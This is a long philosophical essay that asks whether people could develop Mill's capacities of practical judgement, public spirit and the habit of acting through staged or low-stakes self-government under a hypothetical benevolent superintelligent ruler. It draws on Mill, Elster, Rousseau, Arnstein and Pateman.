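# Can People Develop Their Capacities in Staged or Low-Stakes Self-Government?

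## The question and the kinds of practice a ruler could offer

Political philosophers have defended self-government both because it protects people's interests and tends to produce tolerable laws, and because it changes the people who take part in it. John Stuart Mill gives the best-known statement of the second, educative argument in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He imagines a despot of "superhuman mental activity" who governs perfectly well, and objects that his subjects would still stagnate. Most people, he argues, will not take the trouble to think when their thinking can have no outward effect, and they will not care for their country if they have nothing to do for it.

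An obvious reply to Mill is that a benevolent superintelligent despot with attention to spare could run public affairs well and also give its subjects ways to practise governing, such as towns that manage themselves, simulated crises and political games. This reply accepts most of Mill's psychology, including the claim that faculties grow by exercise, and denies only that the exercise has to involve real power. Whether it succeeds depends on which part of real responsibility develops people's faculties. The reply in this form leaves that question open because it groups together several kinds of practice that have little in common.

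### The ruler and the capacities

A superintelligent ruler, in this report, is a hypothetical AI system that is far more able than any human, means well, and holds final authority over human affairs. It is close to one form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. One of the paper's examples is a friendly superintelligent machine. Such a machine might enforce only a few background conditions and be almost invisible in daily life. A ruler could therefore hold final authority and still leave some decisions to people, and the reply to Mill depends on that possibility.

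A separate literature covers whether anyone could build such a ruler or should trust it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies six tests to a superintelligent authority with a limited mandate. The tests include legitimacy, accountability and whether the authority can be corrected, and Rost finds structural failures on four of the six. The paper mentions effects on human agency and development only in a list of further dimensions that the tests leave out. Mill's charge concerns those effects, so it would stand even if the ruler passed all six tests.

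The capacities at issue are the three that Mill expects self-government to develop: practical judgement, public spirit, and the habit of acting rather than waiting to be provided for. This list condenses his third chapter; Mill himself divides mental excellence into intellectual, practical and moral. Practical judgement is the ability to decide a particular public matter soundly when information is incomplete and somebody is waiting for an answer. Mill describes public spirit in the private citizen who has to "weigh interests not his own" and comes to feel himself one of the public. The habit of acting is easiest to see where it is missing, in people who treat a bad result as something outside their control.

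A person can have one of these three capacities without the others. Someone who judges budgets well may care about nobody outside their family, and someone devoted to their neighbours may wait years for someone else to mend the road. A form of practice could well develop one capacity without improving the other two.

### Five arrangements

The reply covers at least five arrangements.

*Games* and *simulations* are both staged arenas, settings whose problems someone has made up for people to practise on. Writers on training have long used the two words loosely, but Kaufman, in *Simulation in Health Professional Education*, separates them. Games do not try to replicate reality, and they have rules, a scoring system, and winners and losers. Simulations let people explore and practise inside a model of reality, without scores or competition. A simulation game combines a simplified working model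 with a contest. The important property of a simulation is its fidelity, or how closely the training situation resembles the real one, which has a physical side and a functional side. For self-government the functional side presumably counts for more. A mock council with the right information, options and responses teaches something even in a school gymnasium, but one that gets these wrong probably does not, even in an exact copy of the council chamber.

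An *advisory body* deals with real problems but has no power to decide them. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) arranges many examples from American programmes for poor neighbourhoods on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and advisory bodies sit around the middle. There, officials either consult people without any assurance of heeding them, or seat a few residents on a committee and let them advise indefinitely while keeping the right to judge whether the advice is feasible.

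Under *local autonomy subject to override*, residents decide and the decision takes effect unless the ruler steps in. An override is a superior's power to reverse a decision, even if the superior never uses it. Economists who study firms call this arrangement informal delegation. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) describes the superior as "retaining the decision right but often rubber-stamping" what the subordinate proposes.

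Under *local autonomy without override*, the ruler has bound itself to let the decision stand. A ruler with final authority may not be able to do this. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assume that nobody inside a firm can, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Delegation therefore depends on an understanding that the boss finds worth keeping. A superintelligent ruler's promise might depend on the same kind of understanding, or it might be secured by a technical limit that the ruler cannot remove. For now the arrangement is hypothetical, but it is useful because it marks the far end of the range.

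### Four components of responsibility

What distinguishes the five is how much of real responsibility each contains, and it helps to divide responsibility into four components.

*Stakes* are what the participants or other people stand to gain or lose from a decision. *Influence* is how much the outcome depends on what the participants choose. A decision has *finality* to the extent that no superior reverses it or repairs the harm it does. *Answerability* is having to justify the decision to the people it affects.

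This division is an analytical aid, not a standard taxonomy, though parts of it have precedents. Rost, for instance, follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in treating answerability as one element of accountability, along with transparency and the possibility of sanctions. Arnstein's ladder is much better known, but it measures only citizens' power over the outcome. That suited her purpose, which was to expose sham participation. The ladder is less useful for asking what participation does to people, because two groups on the same rung may face very different stakes, and only one of them may have to explain itself to angry neighbours.

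In practice, one component can be present without another. Mill names jury service as one of the schools of citizenship, and an English jury has grave stakes (someone else's liberty) and great influence, but gives no reasons to anyone. A mayor who has to defend a decision made by the national government is answerable for it but had no influence over it. Some components also overlap, chiefly finality and stakes, as the example below shows.

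### The flood wall and the clinic

A hypothetical river town of 5,000 people can afford a flood wall or a clinic, but not both. The river last flooded a generation ago, and the nearest doctor is an hour away. The wall would protect the low streets but push some of the water onto farms downstream.

The ruler could make the real decision and offer the residents an evening game on a related theme. Two teams spend counters on an invented island, dice rolls determine the storms, and the higher score wins. The players may get good at dividing a budget under uncertainty. A team that neglects its sea defences loses the match and can play another the same evening.

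In the simulation, residents make decisions for a model of their own town. The ruler supplies the model with the true river records and the true ages and incomes of the population. An assembly makes its choice and sees twenty years of simulated results in an afternoon. If it chooses the clinic, the model may show flooding in streets that everyone in the room knows. That could be harrowing, and it could teach them a great deal. The ruler then resets the model, having meanwhile built whatever it thought best in the real town. If the ruler waited for the assembly's choice and took it into account, the exercise was an advisory body, even if the ruler called it a simulation.

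In an open advisory body, a panel of residents hears the engineers and the doctors and recommends the clinic, and the ruler decides. The stakes are now real, because somebody will live with the result. The residents' influence is uncertain, and Arnstein's cases show how widely it varies under the same label. At a meeting in New Haven, officials with a proposal for federal money asked for a show of hands for and against a health clinic. They mentioned no cost or alternative, and an observer compared the vote to asking who favours motherhood. In Denver, planners planned courses to teach poor residents to be better consumers, because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead.

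The Denver residents had influence because they knew something the planners did not. A superintelligent ruler would probably know it already. It could listen to the flood-wall panel with full attention and never have reason to change its mind. Even honest consultation would then give the panel about as much influence as the crowd in New Haven had.

Under autonomy subject to override, the town votes for the clinic and the money is spent on it, but the ruler can still intervene. It can stop the builders, or let them finish and then send pumps and boats if the river floods. Either way, the town's decision is not fully final. The promise of rescue also lowers the stakes, because residents who know that the ruler will let nobody drown are risking only their property. A kind ruler would find it hard to withhold that promise.

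Without override, the ruler leaves both the decision and its results alone. If the town has chosen the clinic and the river floods, families lose their houses, perhaps some people die, and the councillors who argued for the clinic meet the survivors in the street the next morning. All four components are fully present. This arrangement also conflicts most with the ruler's good intentions, because keeping the promise means standing by during a disaster the ruler could prevent.

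| Arrangement | Stakes | Influence | Finality | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | A score | Over the game only | None: play again | None |
| Simulation | None outside the model | Over the model only | None: the model resets | Acted at most |
| Advisory body | Real | From almost none to considerable | None | Weak: the ruler decides |
| Autonomy subject to override | Real, smaller if rescue is certain | Large while the ruler holds back | Conditional | Present, though residents can blame the ruler |
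| Autonomy without override | Real | Full | Full | Full |

The components tend to increase together down the table. People trained on a simulator and people who run a free town would differ in all of them, so comparing the two groups would not show which component matters. Comparing neighbouring rows is more informative. The two kinds of autonomy differ mainly in finality, so comparing them comes closest to testing whether a power held in reserve does harm by itself.

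A low-stakes arena is a setting in which people make real decisions about minor matters. It results from reducing one component while leaving the others alone, so low-stakes self-government is not a sixth row. For example, the ruler might keep control of the flood wall and permanently hand over the park benches. The residents would then have full influence and finality over something that worries nobody. A benevolent ruler gives up almost nothing by making such an offer, so it is a likely one.

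The table also records facts, but people act on their beliefs, which can be wrong. Residents might mistake a good enough simulation for the real thing, or wrongly suspect that a real vote is a sham. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises a dozen futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, a "protector god" AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny. Its inhabitants would feel that their decisions were final when they were not. If belief motivates people's effort, deception might develop their capacities as effectively as the truth, at least until someone found out.

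### Skill, motive and the good of governing oneself

Suppose the town runs its simulation every month for ten years. Whether the residents have become better at such decisions is a question about transfer, meaning improvement gained in practice that shows up in the real task. If a superintelligent ruler takes every decision that matters, it is not obvious what the real task would be. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), which is about learning alongside AI in general, suggests one candidate. It argues that citizens already delegate lawmaking, and that they keep their agency as long as they can still understand, criticise and replace their representatives. Not everyone needs every skill for this, provided that some people can interpret the system and those it affects can challenge it. This target is more modest than Mill's, which was to raise the average citizen. Even so,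 people could reach it only partly, because they could understand and criticise a ruler whose authority is final but could not replace it.

Another question is whether the residents have come to want to use the skill. A person might read a flood model expertly and still stay home on the night of the real meeting. Two of the three capacities, public spirit and the habit of acting, are largely matters of motive, so evidence that simulators teach skills would not show that they develop these capacities.

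One could also ask whether the town has been governing itself at all, in the sense that makes self-government worth having. For some philosophers, that is the whole issue. Rost cites the view that running local affairs is valuable in its own right, even where a higher authority would do it better. Rost also cites Philip Pettit's view that anyone who can interfere with people at will dominates them, even without ever interfering. On either view, ten years of excellent simulation would not be self-government in this sense, whatever research showed about how much people learned from it.

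The following sections cover skill and motive. They cover the value of self-government in itself only where an argument about development depends on it, as it would if people stopped making an effort because they knew the ruler could take back their powers.

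## Mill on the despot who lets people manage local affairs

Mill opens the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* by attacking a saying he describes as very old, that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He grants that the despot governs well, and sets aside the practical difficulty that a king would have to be all-seeing to do so in a twenty-four-hour day. A superintelligent ruler would not face this difficulty, so Mill's argument applies to it with little adjustment.

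### The argument in steps

The original is a run of rhetorical questions and aphorisms. As a list of premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Under an absolute ruler, however good, the subjects have no say in their collective affairs. At most they can make suggestions, and few of them can expect anyone in power to notice.
2. Almost nobody takes the trouble to think when the thought can have no outward effect, or to prepare for a function that they have no chance of performing.
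3. People come to care only about the things they act for, and that includes their country.
4. Faculties and feelings that people do not use fail to grow, and those that a nation already has decay.
5. So the subjects of even a perfect despot will be short of practical judgement, public spirit and the habit of acting.
6. The most important merit a government can have is that it improves the people who live under it.
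7. So good despotism is a false ideal, however well the despot manages everything else.

The sixth step comes from the second chapter, and Mill takes the fourth more or less for granted. His argument depends mostly on the second step, his premise about motivation. He allows some exceptions to it: a few people enjoy thinking for its own sake, officials learn the maxims of their trade, and private business exercises everyone's mind within a narrow range. But he expects the rest to understand public matters, at best, as people understand a craft when they have never handled a tool. Later in the chapter he adds that the certainty of failure restrains effort more effectively than active discouragement does. This is partly why he thinks a good despot can do more damage than a bad one, who may leave people alone once he has his pleasures. The good despot insists on doing their business better than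 they can.

Of the four components of responsibility, the motivational premise mainly concerns influence, and fairly little influence is enough to satisfy it. Mill requires only "the prospect of some practical use" for the results of thinking. A resident who expects to sway a vote on street lighting has that prospect, even though the stakes are small and a higher authority could reverse the vote.

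The premise looks too strong as a general claim about thinking. Chess players and people who manage imaginary football teams think hard for years with no outward effect, and they are far more than a few minds in a generation. Mill could restrict the premise to public affairs, where the thinking is duller and the rewards come slowly. That version is more plausible, but a clever enough ruler could get around it by making a drainage budget as absorbing as chess. The third premise is harder to get around, because players may care intensely about winning and about their teammates, but the game gives them nothing to do for their town.

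### The liberal despot

Mill anticipates this reply in the same chapter, where he imagines a despot who holds his power in reserve and lets public business go on "as if the people really governed themselves". This despot allows a free press and lets local people manage local affairs without interfering. He may also surround himself with elected councils, while keeping taxation and the final say over law and administration. In this report's terms, the arrangement is local autonomy subject to override, with an advisory body added.

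Mill says this arrangement would remove a considerable part of the evils of despotism. Political activity and capacity could grow, and the public would form opinions that did not merely echo the government's. So he does not believe that people develop only where they are sovereign. Mill accepts the reply's claim about development where the ruler hands over some real business, but he objects that the arrangement cannot last.

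The difficulty starts when public opinion turns against the ruler. Every government displeases many people, and these people now have newspapers and councils in which to object, so a majority will eventually oppose him on something. If he gives way, he stops being a despot and becomes a constitutional king, whom the people cannot remove but whose policies they decide. If he suppresses the opposition, he returns to plain despotism. If he refuses to give way but lets the opposition continue, Mill foresees a lasting quarrel between the people and one man, which can end only when the monarch submits or makes way for someone who will.

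The town with the flood wall shows how this might happen. The residents vote for the clinic, and the ruler stops the builders and gives a good explanation. The local paper prints the explanation alongside forty letters against it. At the next election every candidate promises to build the clinic anyway, and the ruler has to decide whether to let the town's votes take effect.

Mill's options are not quite complete, because the ruler might persuade its opponents by argument. A ruler much abler than any human might do so nearly every time. Mill would probably answer that a public which always ends up agreeing with its ruler is still an echo, but that answer seems unfair if the ruler's arguments are honest and sound.

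The ruler might also always yield on some questions and never on others. Mill admired an arrangement of this kind between Britain and its settler colonies in North America and Australia. By 1861 the colonies made their own laws and could even tax British goods, while Britain decided on war and peace for all of them. The Crown and Parliament could veto colonial laws, but rarely did, and then only on questions that concerned the whole empire. Mill describes this as the fullest measure of internal self-government, so he evidently thought a rarely used veto was compatible with it. But Britain stopped meddling only after a Canadian rebellion, and Mill thought it should let the colonies leave if they ever wanted to.

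### "On sufferance"

Mill thinks that even if the liberal despotism lasted, it would deliver the benefits of freedom very imperfectly, because the citizens "could never forget that they held it on sufferance". The ruler could at any moment take back what he had granted, and the citizens would legally be the slaves of an indulgent master.

Mill does not explain how this knowledge would stunt anyone. The most likely explanation comes later in the chapter, where he discusses people who are left out of the constitution. He says they are discouraged by feeling that their success depends on the impression they make on a body they don't belong to. He adds that freedom invigorates character most in someone who is, or expects to become, as full a citizen as anybody else. By the same reasoning, townspeople who know the ruler can cancel their vote will put less effort into voting well.

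But in the same passage Mill says that this "matter of feeling" counts for less than the practical discipline people get from performing public functions, which the liberal despot's subjects would have. He is also satisfied if people are merely looking forward to full citizenship. Presumably, then, a reserve power does less harm while people expect it to end, though this only helps the case for a temporary ruler.

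A despot who wanted capable subjects might instead try to educate them. Mill says that really educating the people would be the best defence of despotism, but that any real education eventually makes them claim control of their own actions. His example is the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy, who had Jesuit teachers. In general, he says, anything that strengthens people's faculties, even slightly, makes them want to use those faculties more freely.

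If that is right, the better a programme of practice works, the less willing its participants will be to go on merely practising, which is awkward for the ruler who runs it. If a town ran its simulation for ten years without once asking to run itself, Mill would take this as evidence that the simulation had taught it very little. However, the generalisation has little support. The French philosophers were exceptional people, and most pupils of the Jesuits presumably never demanded anything of the kind. Someone can also enjoy exercising a skill without wanting the power that would normally go with it.

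### Juries, parish offices and paving

Mill's concession to the liberal despot fits the rest of the book, because he relies throughout on small-scale participation in public affairs. In the third chapter he credits the popular courts and assembly of ancient Athens with raising the average citizen above any other mass of people in history. He then says that jury service and parish offices have a similar but much smaller effect on Englishmen of the lower middle class, making them very different beings from men who have only kept accounts or served in a shop.

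Mill offers little evidence. He infers the quality of Athenian audiences from the quality of the speeches they heard. He only asserts his claim about English jurors and parish officers, and the men who filled parish offices may have been more capable to begin with. Research on jurors, covered in a later section, tests the claim better than he could.

Mill's fifteenth chapter is more useful, because there he explains what he thinks small arenas contribute. Between elections, he says, most citizens take part in national politics by reading newspapers, attending meetings and petitioning the authorities. They practise thinking "without the responsibilities of action", which for most people means little more than absorbing somebody else's thoughts. People who hold local office have to act, and cannot leave all the thinking to others. He therefore calls local institutions the chief instrument for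 the public education of citizens.

Mill also treats the low stakes of local administration as an advantage. Bad paving or lighting in a town hurts hardly anyone except its inhabitants. Since less depends on the quality of local administration, he argues, a state can give more weight to what the work does for the people who do it. He therefore recommends low-stakes arenas for educational reasons, and his objection is to unreal responsibility. A parish officer's responsibility for a road is real because his neighbours will use the road even if he repairs it badly.

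It is less clear how far the objection extends to simulations. Mill's stated worry about newspaper readers is that they let others think for them. A participant in a simulated flood who has to choose between the wall and the clinic cannot easily do that, though they too are thinking without the responsibilities of action. A demanding simulation might therefore be better exercise than reading the news. Mill's remark that affection needs something to do (the third premise above) is a clearer objection to simulations.

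Local responsibilities can also be too small to develop people's capacities in the way Mill wants. He thinks it hopeless to expect able people to sit on a Paving Board or a Drainage Commission. He wants one council to handle all of a town's business because nothing less will attract them. Without them, he says, local government becomes worthless or worse as a school, and members use it to pursue their own interests. A ruler that let people manage only the park benches would give them even less responsibility than a Paving Board has. Mill also observes that people may govern a village tolerably well for generations and still have little sympathy with anyone beyond it.

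Mill also wants the central government to supervise local bodies by inspecting them, publishing what they do and enforcing general laws. In extreme cases it may need the power to dissolve a local council or dismiss its executive, but not to appoint replacements or suspend the institutions. He compares a government that does everything to a schoolmaster who does his pupils' exercises for them, which makes him popular but teaches them little. But he thinks a school with no schoolmaster is no better. A superintelligent ruler could be an outstanding schoolmaster in this sense, supplying knowledge and leaving the town to apply it. However, Mill accepts an override when the people can control whoever holds it, and in his scheme the central authority answers to a Parliament that the citizens help to elect.

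In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill gives a related reason for leaving real business to ordinary people, even if the government employed all the best talent in the country. He argues that schooling alone does not prepare people to act, and that those who expect the government to do everything have their faculties "only half developed". But he complicates this argument by adding that the qualities that overcome difficulties are valuable only because the difficulties exist, and that people should not preserve difficulties as hunters preserve game, for the exercise of pursuing them.

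A ruler that could stop every flood but allowed a few, so that residents could learn from them, would be letting people come to harm for the sake of their education. A simulation avoids this objection because it harms nobody. But if skill in dealing with floods is valuable because real floods require it, it loses most of its value once the ruler can deal with them all. Mill did not have to face this problem, because he assumed that the need for practical judgement could shrink but never disappear. He also wanted ability spread widely because he thought an intelligent and active public was the only security against oppression by its governors. That second reason holds only if the public can restrain them.

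### The despot who works to end his own rule

Mill makes an exception for despotism that prepares people to do without it. He excuses a temporary dictator in a free country if the dictator uses all his power to remove the obstacles to freedom, as Solon and Pittacus did in ancient Greece. For people just out of slavery, Mill proposes a "government of leading-strings", named after the straps that held up toddlers as they learned to walk. Such a government can compel obedience but seldom does, and it leaves people to do much for themselves. This is close to the ruler with an override, but Mill accepts it only as a way of teaching people to govern themselves.

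In *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, Chiu and Taylor reconstruct the stages of this training from several of Mill's works. The despot first teaches obedience and steady work. He then replaces direct commands with general laws, which leave people some discretion. Mill is vague about how this happens, and Chiu and Taylor suggest that his writings on peasant farmers could fill the gap. A farmer with secure tenure and a fixed rent keeps whatever he produces above the rent, so he has reason to plan, save and use his judgement. Next the despot encourages his subjects to resist local tyrants, and summons their representatives to councils that advise him on matters beyond their own villages. Eventually these councils acquire constitutional power and the despot is no longer needed.

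Hardly any of this training is staged, because the farmer lives on the results of his own decisions. The Irish cottier was in the opposite position. He was a tenant whose rent rose with competition until, as Mill saw it, he had nothing to gain by working hard and nothing to lose by being reckless. Mill thought anyone would be idle in that position. Both men choose how to work, but only the farmer is better or worse off for his choices, and the motivational premise doesn't emphasize this difference in stakes.

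The advisory councils are a partial exception, because they seldom thwart the king. Mill still values them for the political education they provide, since people in different localities learn that they have interests in common. So by his account a body without power can widen people's sympathies, at least when it considers real national business.

Chiu and Taylor find no satisfactory explanation in Mill of why a despot would work towards his own removal. Mill hints that rivalry might lead him to do so, as when a king strengthens the common people against the nobles and his heirs later find that they cannot take the power back. A superintelligent ruler without rivals would not have this reason. For peoples he considered uncivilised, Mill relied instead on foreign rulers, especially expert administrators like those of the East India Company, his own employer. But Chiu and Taylor point out that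 expertise does not guarantee that administrators will share the interests of the people they govern.

Mill's account of India supports them. British officials in Bengal mistook a class of hereditary rent collectors for landowners, gave them the land, and so burdened the peasants with a useless landlord class. Elsewhere, Britain guaranteed Indian princes protection from invasion and revolt. In a passage Chiu and Taylor quote, Mill says this guarantee removed the only checks that restrained the princes or kept any vigour in them, and that they became either extortionate or helpless. This is an early version of the worry that guaranteed rescue weakens the people it protects, although protecting princes from revolt is not much like protecting townspeople from floods.

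Some critics see the whole exception as an excuse for empire. Chiu and Taylor cite Uday Mehta, who accuses Mill of putting progress before consent and so overlooking exploitation, and Jennifer Pitts, who says he avoided asking whether colonial rule was inherently prone to abuse. Chiu and Taylor defend Mill as more detailed and self-critical than this suggests, but they do not think his theory succeeds. *Representative Democracy and Colonial Inspirations* argues that Mill also saw much of the English lower classes as half-civilised, and used the same reasoning to justify limiting their influence.

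The defence of Mill's seriousness seems fair, but it does not answer the critics' main point. Mill leaves the decision about when people are ready for self-government to rulers who would lose their power by saying yes. In the same chapter, he celebrated self-government in Canada and held that India was nowhere near ready for it, and Indians had no way to appeal that judgment. Besides, the exception covers only a ruler that means to leave. The reply to Mill concerns one that keeps final authority for good, which by his standards no amount of careful training would excuse.

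### Motivation and force

Mill makes two independent claims against the liberal despot. The first is that people do not exert themselves where their efforts cannot matter. The second is that a despot who lets their efforts matter will not remain a despot for long.

The first argument counts against games, simulations and powerless advisory panels, with the reservations already given. It counts for little against a ruler that really leaves towns to manage their own affairs, since Mill agrees that people's capacities would grow there. He rejects that arrangement mainly because he thinks it would be unstable.

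That claim assumes a monarch whom the people can force to give way. Mill gives the reasons in other chapters. In Chapter 5 he says that unwritten limits on legal powers hold only while they match the real distribution of strength, and that every constitution contains some power that would win a fight. In Chapter 16 he says that the only reliable last defence against a despotic government is the army's sympathy with the people. Without it, the government can hold on. He thought Austria could long rule both Hungary and Italy by force if it stationed Hungarian regiments in Italy and Italian regiments in Hungary. In Chapter 18 he even lists as an advantage of rule by an advanced country that "irresistible force" protects the rulers from the insecurity of native despots, and he does not predict there that they must succumb.

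So the quarrel between ruler and people can end only one way if the ruler needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers who may side with the people. A superintelligent ruler might need none of them. A later section covers whether another version of the instability claim applies to such a ruler, along with the historical cases in which rulers granted self-government and then had to live with it.

Mill cannot fully press his objections about sufferance and instability against the same ruler. If the people could force the ruler to yield, their liberty would rest on their own strength, and the ruler's right to revoke it would be a formality. Mill regards the British Crown's power to refuse assent to laws this way, because constitutional morality has nullified it. If the people could not force the ruler to yield, they would truly hold their liberty on sufferance, but nothing would make the arrangement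 unstable.

If nobody can force the ruler, Mill's remaining objection is that people hold their powers only on sufferance. His view that education creates a demand for control could make this problem worse. As people grew more capable, they would ask for more power, be refused with no way to overcome the refusal, and perhaps learn that asking was useless. Mill's remark about the certainty of failure suggests that they would then stop trying. But he asserts the harm of sufferance in a single sentence and never shows that people try less hard because someone else holds a power in reserve.

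## Can an activity staged for its educational effect still educate?

A ruler might get around Mill's premise about motivation by making its exercises absorbing enough, but that would not obviously answer an objection from the political theorist Jon Elster. He argues that political activity improves people only while they are trying to achieve something else, so an institution that exists to improve them defeats its own purpose. If he is right, a simulated council could be as gripping as chess and still fail because everyone in it knew it was meant to improve them.

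### Elster's by-product argument

Elster's *The Market and the Forum* (1986) compares three views of politics. Social choice theory treats politics like a market, as a way of combining people's existing preferences, and requires only that they vote in private. In Elster's simplified account, Jürgen Habermas wants public debate to change those preferences until people agree for good reasons. Theorists of participatory democracy, from Mill to Carole Pateman, see the goal of politics as transforming and educating the participants.

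Elster accepts that participation can educate people but objects to treating this as its main point. He argues that people get satisfaction, self-respect or education from political work only if they do it seriously, which requires a purpose beyond those benefits, such as passing a law or settling a dispute. Someone who takes part mainly for the benefits has no such purpose, so the benefits disappear. Elster therefore calls them "essentially by-products" of political activity. Anyone who defends an institution by appealing to these benefits is asking people to adopt it for something they will get only by caring about something else.

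Elster had already discussed such states in general in *Sour Grapes* (1983). Sleep is a familiar example. A person can decide to go to bed, but trying hard to fall asleep tends to keep them awake.

Elster's political example is Chartism, the British working-class movement of the 1830s and 1840s that petitioned Parliament for a People's Charter, which included votes for all men. In 1980 the historian E. P. Thompson was asked in the *Sunday Times* whether a rally in Trafalgar Square would have any impact. "That's not really the point, is it?" he answered. He said the rally showed that democracy was alive and gave people self-respect, and that Chartism had been terribly good for the Chartists although they never got the Charter. Elster replies that no Chartist would have talked like this. He argues that they fought seriously for the Charter because they believed they might get it, and that their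 self-respect was a side effect.

He says the same of art, science, athletics and chess. A chess player who claims to play for elegance rather than to win is in bad faith, because a player can win elegantly or inelegantly but can't lose elegantly. Players do admire some lost games, but they admire them as attempts to win.

The argument is more convincing for self-respect than for skill. A pupil working out when two trains will meet knows that the trains are invented and that the teacher set the problem to teach arithmetic, but usually learns some arithmetic anyway. Pianists improve by practising scales, though nobody wants to hear them. Practical judgement is at least partly a skill like these. Public spirit is more like sleep, which is hard to get by trying. A man who visits his sick neighbour chiefly to become a more caring person is attending to his own character more than to his neighbour.

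Elster is also attacking a purer view than Mill's, and he admits that he presents each view in a stylised form. Mill's parish officer learns from mending a road, but people need the road whether or not he learns anything. The by-product argument is strongest against an institution whose only job is to educate its members, such as a staged arena.

### What founders can keep to themselves

Elster distinguishes between justifying a constitution in advance and assessing it afterwards from a distance. His model of the distant observer is Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured the United States in the 1830s. In *Trial by Jury Considered As A Political Institution*, a passage from *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville doubts whether the jury is useful to litigants but is certain that it is very good for jurors. He attributes Americans' practical intelligence and political good sense mainly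 to their long use of juries in civil cases.

Elster finds the passage coherent as an observation, but it would cause trouble if a judge read it to the jury before a trial. The parties would want to know why their dispute was being used to teach the jurors, and jurors who took the passage seriously would start paying attention to themselves instead of the witnesses.

Elster concedes that the people who design a constitution may "secretly" have such side effects in mind, as long as they do not invoke them in public. His *Publicity and Secrecy in Juries* names three aims for a jury system: accurate verdicts, right sentences and awards, and efficiency. A footnote adds that we might also want the system to improve the jurors' characters, and cites Tocqueville. Although this mentions a side effect publicly, it doesn't conflict with his argument, because the improvement is an additional benefit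 and the verdicts still justify the system.

Human founders of an institution can usually stay quiet about an educational motive without lying, because they have other true reasons to give. Founders of a jury system, for example, can say that somebody has to decide lawsuits and that juries are a check on judges. A superintelligent ruler has fewer such reasons. If it would choose between a flood wall and a clinic better than the town would, a resident might ask why it left the choice to them. The honest answer might be that choosing is good practice for the residents, but on Elster's view, telling them so would spoil the practice.

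The ruler could also answer that the town belongs to its residents and that they have a right to run it, even badly. Elster's argument does not apply to this reason, which does not depend on what the residents will learn. But the ruler can give this reason only if it really hands over the decision. In a simulation the ruler keeps control of the real town, so the only reasons left for holding one are its effect on the people who take part and the pleasure they might take in it.

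### The disclosure problem

A ruler that stages a crisis therefore has to decide what to tell the participants. They may stop trying if they know it is invented, but if they don't know, the ruler is deceiving them about something that matters to them.

The Chartists in Elster's example were serious because they believed they might win their Charter, though they never did. They were fighting a real Parliament, and nobody had arranged their hopes for them. That distinguishes them from people whom a clever ruler has deceived into a similar belief, even if the deception could also make those people serious.

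In *Emile* (1762), part treatise and part novel, Rousseau describes a tutor who rarely gives his pupil orders. He controls the boy's surroundings so that every lesson seems to come from the nature of things. Rousseau advises teachers to let the pupil believe he is in control while they keep control themselves. When Emile cannot see the point of learning to find his bearings, the tutor takes him for a walk in the forest north of Montmorency and lets him get lost. Tired, hungry and in tears, the boy uses the noon shadows to work out which way is south, where the town lies just behind the trees.

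In another episode, Rousseau says he once looked after a spoiled child who insisted on going out whenever he liked. Rousseau let him go alone, after asking the neighbours to make fun of him and a friend to follow at a distance. The child thought he had defied everyone and that the street was full of strangers. In this report's terms, he had real influence over where he walked, somebody was ready to rescue him, and the consequences were staged.

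Rousseau has the tutor hide his staging because he thinks people accept necessity patiently but resent another person's will. A boy who knew that his tutor had arranged every obstacle would try to please or outwit him, while Emile, who doesn't know, works on the obstacle itself.

The deception does little damage to what Emile learns in the forest, because the shadows point the same way whether or not the tutor planned the walk. Self-government is different because a resident who takes part in a fake vote learns, among other things, that neighbours who organise can change what happens to their town, which is false in that town. The ruler would be teaching people to act by misleading them about what their actions do.

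Carole Pateman's *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970) uses the term "pseudo-participation", taken from the political scientist Sidney Verba, for techniques that make workers feel they are taking part in a decision that management has already made. For example, a supervisor invites questions and leads a discussion, and the workers then accept the plan more readily. Pateman contrasts this with partial participation, in which workers can influence a decision but management has the final say, and full participation, in which everybody has equal power over the outcome. An honest advisory body is a form of partial participation. An openly labelled simulation isn't pseudo-participation either, because nobody in it thinks they are making a real decision. The term does apply to a ruler that presents a simulation as real, or consults people after it has already decided.

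Deception is also risky. Rousseau himself warns that a single lie, once the pupil discovers it, would destroy the whole benefit of the education. He is discussing how to answer children's awkward questions, and does not seem to worry about what would happen if Emile met the friend whom the tutor sends to follow a boy down the street. A town that discovered one fake vote would have reason to doubt every earlier and later vote, including any that the ruler had meant to respect.

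A child eventually outgrows such an arrangement, and when Emile is nearly a man, the tutor explains everything he has done and why. Yet on the last page Emile, about to become a father, asks the tutor to stay and guide him and his wife, saying that he needs him more than ever. Emile is fictional, so this proves nothing about real pupils. But Rousseau was recommending the method, and it is odd to recommend it with the example of a grown man who wants to go on being governed, whom Mill would have counted as a failure.

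A ruler could take a middle course between full disclosure and deceit by telling the town that some of its assemblies will be exercises and others will bind, without saying which. Office workers accept unannounced fire drills because they have agreed to the policy, and they leave the building because the alarm might be real. The townspeople would likewise know the policy and have a reason to try. The drawback, for a ruler that wants to keep control, is that it has to obey the binding votes, since otherwise its announcement would be a lie. If one vote in ten binds, the town governs itself on a tenth of the matters it votes on.

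### Trying hard at something that does not matter

Games provide ample evidence that people who know the stakes are invented need not try less, contrary to what the disclosure problem assumes. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined game-playing, in short, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (quoted in Yorke 2018, *Bernard Suits on Capacities*).

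The full definition has four parts, which golf illustrates. Players aim at a state of affairs that anyone could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. They use only the means the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball by hand. And players accept the rules just because they make the activity possible. Suits calls this acceptance the *lusory attitude*, from the Latin word for play. Golfers know the obstacles are pointless but accept them because there would be no golf without them.

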